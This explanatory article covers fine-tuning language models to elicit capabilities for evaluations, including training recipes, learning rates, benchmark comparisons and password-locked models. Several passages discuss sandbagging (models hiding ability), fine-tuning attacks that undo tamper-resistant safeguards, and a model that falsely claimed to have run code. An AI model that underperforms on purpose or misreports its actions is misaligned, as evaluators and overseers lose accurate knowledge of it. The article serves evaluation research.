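# Fine-tuning a model to measure what it can do: how training choices change the score

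## What it means to fine-tune a model for an evaluation

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then, usually, training it further to follow instructions. Developers, governments and independent testers run evaluations to find out what the finished model can do. Most evaluators give the model a task as a prompt and score the reply. Some first train the model briefly on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning for an evaluation. Fine-tuning matters especially in tests for dangerous abilities, where a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues noted in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that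 major AI developers planned to fine-tune models in such tests.

In an invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, four from each of 250 source passages. She divides the questions into a training set of 400, which the model learns from, a validation set of 100, which she uses to choose settings, and a test set of 500, which she scores once at the end. With a prompt alone, the model gets 42% of the test questions right. After fine-tuning on the training set, it gets 61% right, which is 95 more correct answers.

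The 61% could have several explanations, and we can't tell from the score alone which is right. The model may have been able to answer those 95 questions all along, given a better prompt. It may have learned some of the subject from the 400 examples, or it may have learned only to reply with a single letter, which the scoring program could read. The training may also have included information about the test questions.

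### Why a prompted score can be too low

Greenblatt and colleagues give working definitions, which they call informal. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French-English dictionary. When a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

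The 42% therefore measures what the model exhibited under one prompt. A model may score below its ability because it writes a paragraph where the scorer expects a letter, or because it refuses a question that sounds dangerous. Greenblatt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes behaviours in the "tail" of a model's output, which are rare on a single attempt but common enough to appear when someone samples many times. A test that allows one attempt per question will mostly miss them.

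Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is already capable of on a task. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points to numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research that found the gains from elicitation comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. That range covers elicitation in general, and the techniques AISI lists are prompts, tools, repeated sampling and agent software. It gives evaluators reason to distrust a score from basic prompting, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning in particular will add.

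### What happens during supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. Each pair, a task and a good answer, is called a demonstration. In the invented example, a demonstration is one question with its answer options and the letter of the correct option, such as C.

The question goes in. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the training program reads off the probability of "C". From that it computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct answer had little probability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write the usual loss as

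ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log p_θ(y | x)

where x is the question, y the correct answer, θ the weights, and p_θ(y | x) the probability that the model with those weights gives to y. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 for C makes the loss 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 makes it 0.11. For an answer longer than one piece of text, the program adds the losses of the pieces.

The program then works out, for each weight it may change, which direction of movement would lower the loss, and moves the weights that way. In the simplest form the update is

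θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so that subtracting it moves the weights towards a lower loss, and η is the learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each training step. (Most real training programs rescale the gradient before they apply it, but η still governs the size of the step.) Then the next examples go in, usually several at a time in a batch. With batches of eight, the 400 training questions make 50 steps. That is one epoch, one pass through the whole training set. After three epochs the weights have moved 150 times and the model has processed every question three times.

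Each step of this loop raises the probability of the demonstrated answers, but does not directly target ability. To produce those answers, the model may draw on something it already had, learn something new, adopt the expected format, or memorise the 400 letters. Memorising the letters does not raise the score on 500 unrelated questions, which is why evaluators test on items that were not in the training set. The other three can all raise that score.

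One view is that nearly all of the rise in score after fine-tuning comes from ability the model already had. The superficial alignment hypothesis, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) presents it, holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with users. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence for this view, including that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit weights take up 400 bytes, which seems too little to hold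 a new subject, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

"Up to half" is the best case, though, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Critics of the hypothesis also make a fair point about tasks where scores keep rising through a lot of training. They argue that if the model already had the ability, performance should have levelled off early.

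A single score does not settle the dispute. Donoway and colleagues separate fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, and observe that both can start from identical scores and improve with more data. Li and Liu similarly conclude that a gain after training does not by itself show whether the model's existing behaviours became more likely or it gained new ones. The rise from 42% to 61% could reflect either.

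### The decisions in every protocol

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, from choosing items to scoring outputs. Fine-tuning adds a training recipe to that set. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for a test makes all of the following choices, even if only by leaving a software default in place.

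- Data: which demonstrations go in, how many there are, and who or what wrote the answers. Li and Liu stress that the loss only raises the probability of answers it is given, so demonstrations with no trace of the target behaviour provide no signal towards it.
- Format: how each example looks as text, including the instruction, the answer options and the form of the answer.
- Weights trained: in full-weight training every weight of the model may change. The common cheap alternative is a LoRA adapter, a small pair of trainable matrices added to a frozen layer, where only the pair changes.
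- Learning rate: how far each step moves the weights.
- Epochs: how many times the model goes through the training set.
- Stopping rule: whether training runs for a fixed length or ends early, for instance when the loss on the validation set no longer falls.
- Split: which items go into the training, validation and test sets, and whether related items (the four questions on one passage) stay together.
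- Seeds: the random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples. Seed variance is the spread of scores when the same recipe is run again with only the seed changed, and the evaluator decides how many seeds to run and what to do with the different results.
- Scoring: what counts as a correct answer, how many attempts the model gets, and which score goes into the report.

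The invented example specifies the split sizes and little else, so two competent evaluators could make different choices about the rest and get different scores for the same model.

### Two opposite errors

A badly tuned run misses ability that the model has. If the learning rate is too low or the epochs too few, the weights hardly move. If the learning rate is too high, the weights can overshoot on every step and the model may end up worse than it started. Good settings do not make up for poor demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues add that supervised fine-tuning may fail to generalise from a small set of good ones. One comparison in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used a model whose ability the experimenters had deliberately hidden. Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter reached 39% on average, while putting five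 worked examples in the prompt reached 58%. An evaluator who trusted the fine-tuned score, assuming that fine-tuning always elicits more ability than prompting, would have underestimated the model by 19 points.

Leakage and over-selection both make a score overstate the model's ability. Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches the training or the choice of settings by any route. Over-selection can occur even when the training data has no contact with the test items. For example, if an evaluator tries thirty recipes and reports whichever did best on the test set, the reported score reflects luck as well as ability.

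NAAIMES warns that poor elicitation can underestimate what a model can do, and that elicitation can also overfit, fitting the particular items rather than the ability they are meant to test. Its guidance deals mainly with prompts and answer settings, but a training run can overfit far more than a prompt can.

An evaluator who fears missing an ability tries more recipes, adds more demonstrations and trains for longer, but each of these steps also makes it more likely that chance or leakage will inflate the score. More training data may also teach the model something new. Unlike leakage, such teaching is not in itself a mistake. If a model learns the subject from 400 examples and then correctly answers 61% of fresh questions, that score is accurate for the trained model. It is misleading only if someone presents it as a fact about the model before training.

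*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in testing whether a model already has a bad habit that ordinary prompts do not reveal. The researchers fine-tuned models on blatant examples of the habit but let only a fraction of the trainable weights change. When the fraction was too small, the models learned nothing, and when all the weights could change, models with and without the habit ended up looking alike. An intermediate fraction separated them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with a known tendency to claim that it had run code when it had not, reached 64% of its fully trained score for that behaviour with 5% of the adapter weights, and 0% for two behaviours nobody had found in it. These percentages do not carry over to capability scores, because the study measured tendencies to do things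 a model is known to be capable of. But capability tests have the same problem, since too little training will miss an ability the model has and enough training will teach it one it lacked.

### Testing the method on a known ceiling

An evaluator usually cannot tell which error she has made, because she does not know what the model can do. She cannot read its ability directly from its weights, and the best score so far is little guide to what a better recipe would obtain. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might bring it out.

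They got around this by building models whose hidden ability they knew in advance. A password-locked model is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. To make one, they trained a model on strong and weak answers to the same kind of problem, pairing the strong answers with prompts that contained the password and the weak ones with prompts that didn't. For the coding task, they started from Deepseek-7B-Coder and took the weak answers from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The locked model's score with the password was the known ceiling. To test a fine-tuning recipe, they applied it to the locked model and measured how close the model's score without the password came to that ceiling. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and final scoring.

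Suppose the model in the invented example had been locked in this way, and scored 42% without the password and 70% with it. A recipe that reached 61% would have recovered

(61 − 42) / (70 − 42) = 19 / 28, or about 68%

of the hidden ability. The evaluator would know that her recipe left roughly a third of it behind. Had the recipe reached 80%, she would have cause to look for leakage, or for something the model had learned from the demonstrations.

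Other studies have adopted this set-up. Hofstätter and colleagues used passwords to test a range of elicitation methods, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven password-locked models that score near the ceiling with the password and near chance without it.

A fine-tuning recipe that fails on a password-locked model has a clear defect, but it is much less certain that one that succeeds will also work on an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a locked model can follow a simple rule (password or no password), whereas a natural failure to perform may depend on context in far more complicated ways. They also trained the locked model to give strong answers when the password is present, which may make that ability easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly cautions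 that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals of their own.

Another limitation is that the ceiling measures only the best the locked model does when prompted with the password. The definition of possessing a capability likewise covers only what a model can do when prompted. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them as the evaluator did, so the score with the password doesn't limit what that person can get from the model.

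## Three views of what a fine-tuned score should mean

The same model can get different scores depending on what the evaluator wants to learn. Someone who holds a model's weights can keep training it until it does what they want, so an evaluator who needs to know how far such a person could get will tune her training recipe extensively and report a high score. If she wants to know which of two models is better, she cares more about preparing both in the same way. If she wants a score that a colleague could reproduce next month, she has reason to keep the recipe unchanged.

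On the worst-case view, the score should measure the most that a determined and competent user could get from the model. On the like-for-like view, every model should get the same task training so that their scores are comparable. On the fixed-plan view, the evaluator should set the recipe in advance, run it several times and score it once on unseen items. Researchers often mix these views within one study.

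### The worst-case view

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. People who download the weights can fine-tune the model on any data they have, and when a run goes badly they can change the settings and try again. If they tune better than the evaluator did, the developer will have released the model based on a score that was too low. A score that is too high can cause a delay or an unnecessary safeguard, but the developer can correct that error later. Supporters of the worst-case view conclude that a safety decision needs an upper estimate, so the evaluator should keep improving the recipe until the score stops rising and report that score.

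European policy supports part of this argument. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, starts from the principle that managing serious risks will often require methods that are at least state of the art. The exception is a risk that a less advanced method can conclusively rule out. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data do not yet allow anyone to assess completely. These principles cover risk management in general, but they have an obvious bearing on fine-tuning, because a low score from a weak recipe rules out very little. (The code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, and its safety chapter concerns only a limited number of providers of the most advanced models.)

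Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) give a practical example of testing against a determined user in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to build a safeguard for models with public weights that fine-tuning could not remove. Earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of training steps. One version was meant to block expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers measured this knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for the hazardous material. Ideally, a safeguarded model would score no better than chance on them, even after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

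The researchers attacked their own model with up to 26 fine-tuning set-ups, which varied the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the data, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Many of the set-ups dated from early experiments, but the researchers added others when they found attacks that broke an intermediate version of the safeguard. Adding tests midway because of earlier results makes sense here, since a real attacker would also look for whatever worked, though it would be bad practice in most experiments.

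They also assume an attacker with full access to the weights and a reasonable amount of computing power, enough for 500 training steps, for instance, but not a significant fraction of the amount used to pretrain the model. Anyone with that much could train their own model without the safeguard.

However, their summary measure of tamper resistance averages over the attacks, while a strict worst-case test would use the most damaging one. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model scoring 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, and one attack brings it to 65%. The average is 26.5%, which looks safe, but an attacker who finds the most effective attack gets 65%. Researchers who later re-examined claims of tamper resistance found that modest changes to the fine-tuning could undo safeguards that had passed their developers' own tests.

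The main difficulty with the worst-case view is that nobody can be sure when to stop tuning. A score may level off only because the evaluator has run out of ideas. In the invented example from the previous section, she might try four learning rates, get 61%, 64%, 66% and 66%, and conclude that the ceiling is 66%. Then she adds worked reasoning to the demonstrations and gets 73%. Her 66% was closer to a lower bound on what training could achieve. Heavy tuning also increases the risk that a high score reflects luck or abilities the model learned during the tuning itself.

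Supporters of the view can answer that an attacker's training would also teach the model things. If a few hundred public examples make a harmless model dangerous, that matters when deciding whether to release the weights, wherever the ability came from. Choosing among training recipes by their validation scores limits the role of luck.

To decide when to stop, she can match her effort to that of a particular attacker, as Tamirisa and colleagues did. She can then claim that someone with this much data and computing power would probably get no further than she did, which is weaker than claiming that the model cannot do the task. The claim also assumes that she is as good at fine-tuning as the attacker. The European Commission's chapter similarly makes scrutiny proportionate to the risk, with lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and a full assessment before it goes on the market.

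### The like-for-like view

Developers prepare their models for tests to very different degrees. Some include instructions or question-and-answer data in pretraining. Others choose their mix of pretraining text by checking which mix gives the best scores on benchmarks, which are standard public test sets. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call all of this training on the test task, as distinct from training on the test items themselves. They do not regard training on the test task as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could reliably detect or forbid it.

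Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres up, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. Similarly, the researchers propose fine-tuning every language model on the same, sufficient amount of task data before comparing them. This partly revives a practice from the 2010s, when researchers adapted all the models in a comparison with the same supervised data. Prompting took over only after GPT-3, arguably because it was simpler.

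To test the idea, they took 56 base models (pretrained, but not yet tuned to follow instructions) with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The two benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on world knowledge, and GSM8K, which has maths problems that take several steps. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then onwards began to mention practices of this kind, and fitted the equation

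A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, c_e is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level r, and α is the rate at which it rises after that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same pretraining compute.

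Before fine-tuning, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the weights of every model for three epochs, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards, θ was 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the training, and many rose from chance by ten points or more.

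They also produced such a gap deliberately by training copies of the older models on the task data for one epoch. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they gave both groups further training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment helps to explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. Evaluators usually score the benchmarks ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each possible answer, with no lettered options in the prompt. In this form, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag, and fine-tuning on the MMLU training data removed most of that lead. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead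 there nearly disappeared. Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation, because the items were the same in both formats. The newer models seem mostly to have been better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

Fine-tuning also changed comparisons between model families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model scored at about chance. After the same training, all three families followed much the same trend relative to compute. An evaluator with only the prompted scores could not have told whether a larger Pythia model was better than a smaller one.

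Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether equal preparation would also make different benchmarks agree on which models are better. They took 61 models of up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned every model for every benchmark on that benchmark's own training set, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties,

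τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

so that 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 when they tested the models as they were, and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Put another way, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two maths benchmarks had agreed only modestly, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84. Zhang (2026) gives the practical reason to care: a developer who chose a model by its MMLU score might have chosen a different one by ARC Challenge.

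Fine-tuning may have created this agreement, and the rankings may reflect little about the models as they were before. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted recent ordinary text before fine-tuning them. For base models, that ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51. They expected this because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores. Still, the result is less reassuring for instruction-tuned models, which are the kind most people use.

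Zhang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned score as a measure of a model's potential, and recommend keeping ordinary prompted tests to measure how the model performs as it stands. They also acknowledge that many benchmarks no longer come with training data and that some companies do not make it easy to fine-tune their models.

Equal scores after so much training may not mean that the models were equally able before it. An older model could learn some real mathematics from 600,000 problems, in which case the result shows only that training can close the gap in GSM8K scores. The experiments with lettered options largely answer this doubt for MMLU, but it is harder to settle for GSM8K, which has no lettered options to remove.

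### When the result depends on the training set

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, accept the case for preparing models equally, but object that the result depends on the training data the evaluator chooses. They fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Two evaluators who both prepare models equally could therefore give the same model very different scores, and perhaps rank it differently against a rival. Sometimes there is no obvious dataset to choose. AIME, a set of competition maths problems, has no official training set, and the one for MMLU is largely reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge.

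The earlier results suggest that a poor match matters less on some tasks. Training on MMLU's data removed most of the newer models' lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where the models mainly needed practice with lettered options. Demonstrations of long reasoning probably influence how a model solves a problem as well as how it presents the answer, which would explain why the choice of dataset mattered much more for MATH500.

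Wang and Heckel propose using reinforcement learning instead of a training set. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that a scoring rule rewards more likely. Their method starts with a single question whose answer is known. The model writes many answers to it and is rewarded for the correct ones, which gets it used to the form of the task. The method then moves to the benchmark's own questions, with the correct answers withheld. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. If 20 of the 32 answers are "12", those 20 are rewarded even if the true answer is 14, so the method relies on the model already being right fairly often.

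Changing the single starting question moved the MATH500 score by less than 1%. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis that has no training set, the small model Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. In a trial with a very small model on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

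Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average in published scores. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all of them, the lead almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, stayed ahead. The published scores came from several papers, so some of the 27 points may reflect differences in how people ran the tests.

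The stability comparison is also uneven. Wang and Heckel replaced the entire dataset when testing supervised fine-tuning. When testing their own method, they changed only one example, and the later, longer stage of training used nearly the same questions each time. These smaller changes would probably move the score less.

The method can fail badly when a model starts out weak. When Wang and Heckel left out the starting question on the clinical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Answers that all agree always earn the reward, whether or not they are right. Wang and Heckel add that majority voting does not suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

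### The fixed-plan view

Researchers who take the fixed-plan view treat a score as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. The 500 test questions are a sample, and the evaluator wants to know how well her recipe would do on questions of that kind in general. If she tries several recipes, she can write the test score of recipe i as

s_i = a_i + e_i

where a_i is the accuracy it would reach on an endless supply of similar questions and e_i is the luck of this run on these questions. Reporting the highest s_i is over-selection, and the error can be large. If thirty recipes are equally good, and their luck is independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 4 points too high on average. (Recipes that face the same questions share some of their luck, so the real error is usually smaller.)

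*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated querying of the same held-out items as a form of contamination. When the evaluator changes her training recipe in response to the test scores, information about the test enters the recipe.

The remedy is prespecification: writing down every choice before seeing any test score. The evaluator might commit to a particular learning rate, three epochs, a LoRA adapter and five seeds, and to reporting the average test score across the five runs. She can draw on published procedures, such as AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments. A colleague can then follow the same plan, or check whether she kept to it.

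A plan can include tuning if it specifies how the tuning will work. Zhang and colleagues tried the same three learning rates for every model on every benchmark, then used the validation set, not the test scores, to choose which saved copy of each model to score on the test set.

Their choice of benchmarks was less strict. They excluded six after seeing anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Leaving out cases where a method works badly can make it look better than it is, so a strict planner would have written the exclusion rule beforehand, even though there may be good reasons to drop such benchmarks.

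Sticking to a planned training recipe can lower a model's score if the recipe turns out to be poor. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to fine-tune their models, so they used standard settings and did little to adjust them. For several models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, training with these settings reduced benchmark accuracy. Rather than report those lower scores, the researchers cut the learning rate for these models to a tenth of its original value.

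All of the models with a reduced learning rate were in the newer group, so the reduction could have helped produce the result that newer and older models were equal. The researchers addressed this by trying five learning rates on MMLU, the highest a hundred times the lowest. They gave each newer model the rate that produced its best score and left the older models on their original settings. This favoured the newer models, which also benefited from any luck in the choice of rate, but their lead remained at 0.5 points.

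Supporters of a fixed plan can reduce this drawback by planning for failed training runs. For example, the evaluator might plan to divide the learning rate by ten and retrain if the trained model does worse on the validation set than the prompted one. She can also test the recipe on a password-locked model before committing to it.

These precautions catch a recipe that fails outright, but a mediocre one may pass them all. If a fixed recipe gives 61% in each of five runs and a better recipe would have given 73%, all five scores are 12 points too low for someone who wants to measure the model's best performance. Close agreement between runs shows that the recipe is repeatable, but it is no evidence that the recipe brought out everything the model could do.

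### Where the views part

All three views allow some tuning, but they differ on how much and for which models. A worst-case evaluator tunes each model separately for as long as her assumed attacker would. For a like-for-like comparison, equal treatment could mean using the same settings for every model or running the same search for good settings. The same search seems fairer, since a learning rate that suited most models made Llama 3 8B worse, but it multiplies the compute needed for training. On the fixed-plan view, either approach is acceptable if the evaluator chose it in advance and did not use the test scores for tuning.

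Ranking models by their best run instead of their average can reverse the order. Suppose that five seeds give model A scores of 58%, 60%, 61%, 62% and 64%, while model B gets 62% four times and 63% once. B has the higher average, 62.2% to 61%, but A has the best single run. Someone comparing the two models, or estimating what a recipe normally achieves, should use the averages. But an attacker can train a model five times and keep the best version, so a worst-case evaluator has reason to care about the 64%. Some of that score may be luck with these particular questions, so the evaluator should test that version on new questions before relying on it.

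The views also differ over what counts as an unseen item. In most cases "unseen" can only mean that the item was not used in the evaluator's own training. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public statistics on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure this directly without the data. Giving every model the same fine-tuning evens out their practice with a task, but it does not remove an answer that one of them memorised in pretraining. On the worst-case view, a memorised answer is a concern because it is little evidence of how the model would handle a new problem from an attacker.

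Wang and Heckel's method is a harder case, because the model trains on the test questions but not on their answers. To check whether this inflated the scores, they trained several models on 250 of the MATH500 problems and tested them on the other 250. The models did almost as well on the problems they had not trained on. That may be good enough for a like-for-like comparison, since every model gets the same access to the questions. On the fixed-plan view, only the 250 problems left out of training count as unseen. The method ordinarily trains a model on the same questions used to score it, in which case none of them count as unseen.

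## Learning rate and number of epochs

An evaluator has to choose a learning rate and a number of epochs, whatever she wants her score to mean. Too low a rate or too few epochs can leave an ability hidden, and too high a rate can damage the model.

### Why the best rate depends on curvature

It helps to start with a single weight. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where w is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens as the weight moves away from that value. The gradient is λw, so one update gives

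w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If η is 1/λ, the weight reaches its best value in one step. If η is smaller, the weight approaches that value gradually. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, each step overshoots but still leaves the weight closer than before. If η is above 2/λ, each step overshoots so far that the weight ends up further away than before, and the loss keeps growing.

A model has billions of weights, and the curvature differs from one direction of movement to another. One learning rate has to serve all of these directions, so the one with the sharpest curvature limits how large the rate can be. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, give the classical rule as

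η* ∝ 1/λ_max

where η* is the best learning rate and λ_max is the curvature in the sharpest direction. (Formally, λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) If the sharpest curvature is ten times greater, the best rate should be about ten times lower.

Suppose that in the invented example, with its 150 training steps, the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights settle immediately in the sharp direction and cover 78% of the distance to the minimum in the flat one. At 0.0001, they cover only 1.5% of the distance in the flat direction, so an ability that depends on moving that way stays hidden. At 0.021, the error in the sharp direction grows by 10% per step and ends up more than a million times larger.

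Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which modern networks did best at rates between 2/λ_max and 12/λ_max, although this simple calculation predicts that training will fail at those rates. An evaluator can use the rule to guess which of two set-ups needs a lower rate, but still has to find the rate by trying several.

### What a wrong rate does to a score

Lee and colleagues did this for LoRA adapters on small open models. They were doing ordinary fine-tuning research and did not test for dangerous abilities. In one experiment, they trained Gemma-3-1B, which has about a billion weights, on 100,000 maths examples, with three runs at each of twelve learning rates. The table gives average accuracy at every second rate for standard LoRA and for PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the largest components of the original weights.

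| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.00006 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.0006 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.006 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Standard LoRA did best at a learning rate of about 0.0006. At a tenth of that rate it lost 7 points, scoring 13%, and at ten times that rate it scored zero. An evaluator would notice a score of zero and look for a fault, but could easily accept 13% as the normal result of a weak model. In a test for dangerous abilities, setting the rate too low is therefore the more worrying mistake.

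The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. For standard LoRA it was 0.0002 with 16 examples per batch and about 0.0011 with 128. Batch size made much less difference once the rate was tuned. When Lee and colleagues kept PiSSA's rate at 0.00002 and changed only the batch size, its accuracy never exceeded 16.1%. Tuning the rate brought it to about 20.6% at each of the three batch sizes they tried. They suggest tuning the rate first, with a small or medium batch.

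### When a shared rate distorts a comparison

PiSSA beats standard LoRA by more than 4 points at a learning rate of 0.00002 but loses by almost 4 at 0.002. When each method uses its own best rate, the gap is 0.2 points. A researcher who tried only one rate could have concluded that either method was clearly better, depending on which rate it was.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single learning rate without tuning it. Some papers in this field reported very large improvements over standard LoRA. When Lee and colleagues tuned the rate for standard LoRA and nine of its variants on Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. In their wider experiments, most of which covered only five of the methods, the gaps at the best rates were usually no more than 1 or 2 points, though one reached 2.15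 on a coding task.

The best learning rate varied widely between methods. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA needed a rate ten times lower than standard LoRA, and two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, needed one about 18 times lower. The curvature of the loss at the start of training roughly explains this, because sharper curvature calls for a lower rate. The curvature was about ten times sharper for PiSSA than for standard LoRA, and up to 100 times sharper for OLoRA and LoRA-GA. It correctly predicted which methods needed lower rates, but overstated how much lower the last two had to go.

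These experiments compared training methods on the same model, but curvature can also differ between models. That may be why the shared learning rate in the like-for-like study of 56 models suited most of them but made Llama 3 8B worse.

### Testing the settings on a known ceiling

Trying several learning rates shows which works best, but not whether the best one brings out everything the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues could check this with their password-locked models, because they knew the score each model reached with the password. They used four main tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), solving maths problems (12,500), explaining the mistake in a faulty program (3,726) and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU (15,439).

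For each task, they used 10% of the problems to train the weak model that the locked model would imitate, 40% to lock the model, 30% for elicitation and 20% for scoring. They never tried to unlock a model with problems it had already been trained to answer badly, because the locking and elicitation problems were separate.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained all the weights on one graphics processor by using Lion, an optimiser that needs little memory. Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step, apart from a small correction called weight decay, and the learning rate sets that amount. They used a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the three tasks with written answers and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for MMLU. These values would not suit every other recipe, because optimisers rescale gradients differently and a LoRA adapter typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full-weight training.

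On the tasks with written answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover most of it. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that written answers require fewer demonstrations because they give the model more information and are harder to memorise. A solution to a coding problem may contain hundreds of tokens, each of which adds to the loss, while an MMLU answer is a single letter.

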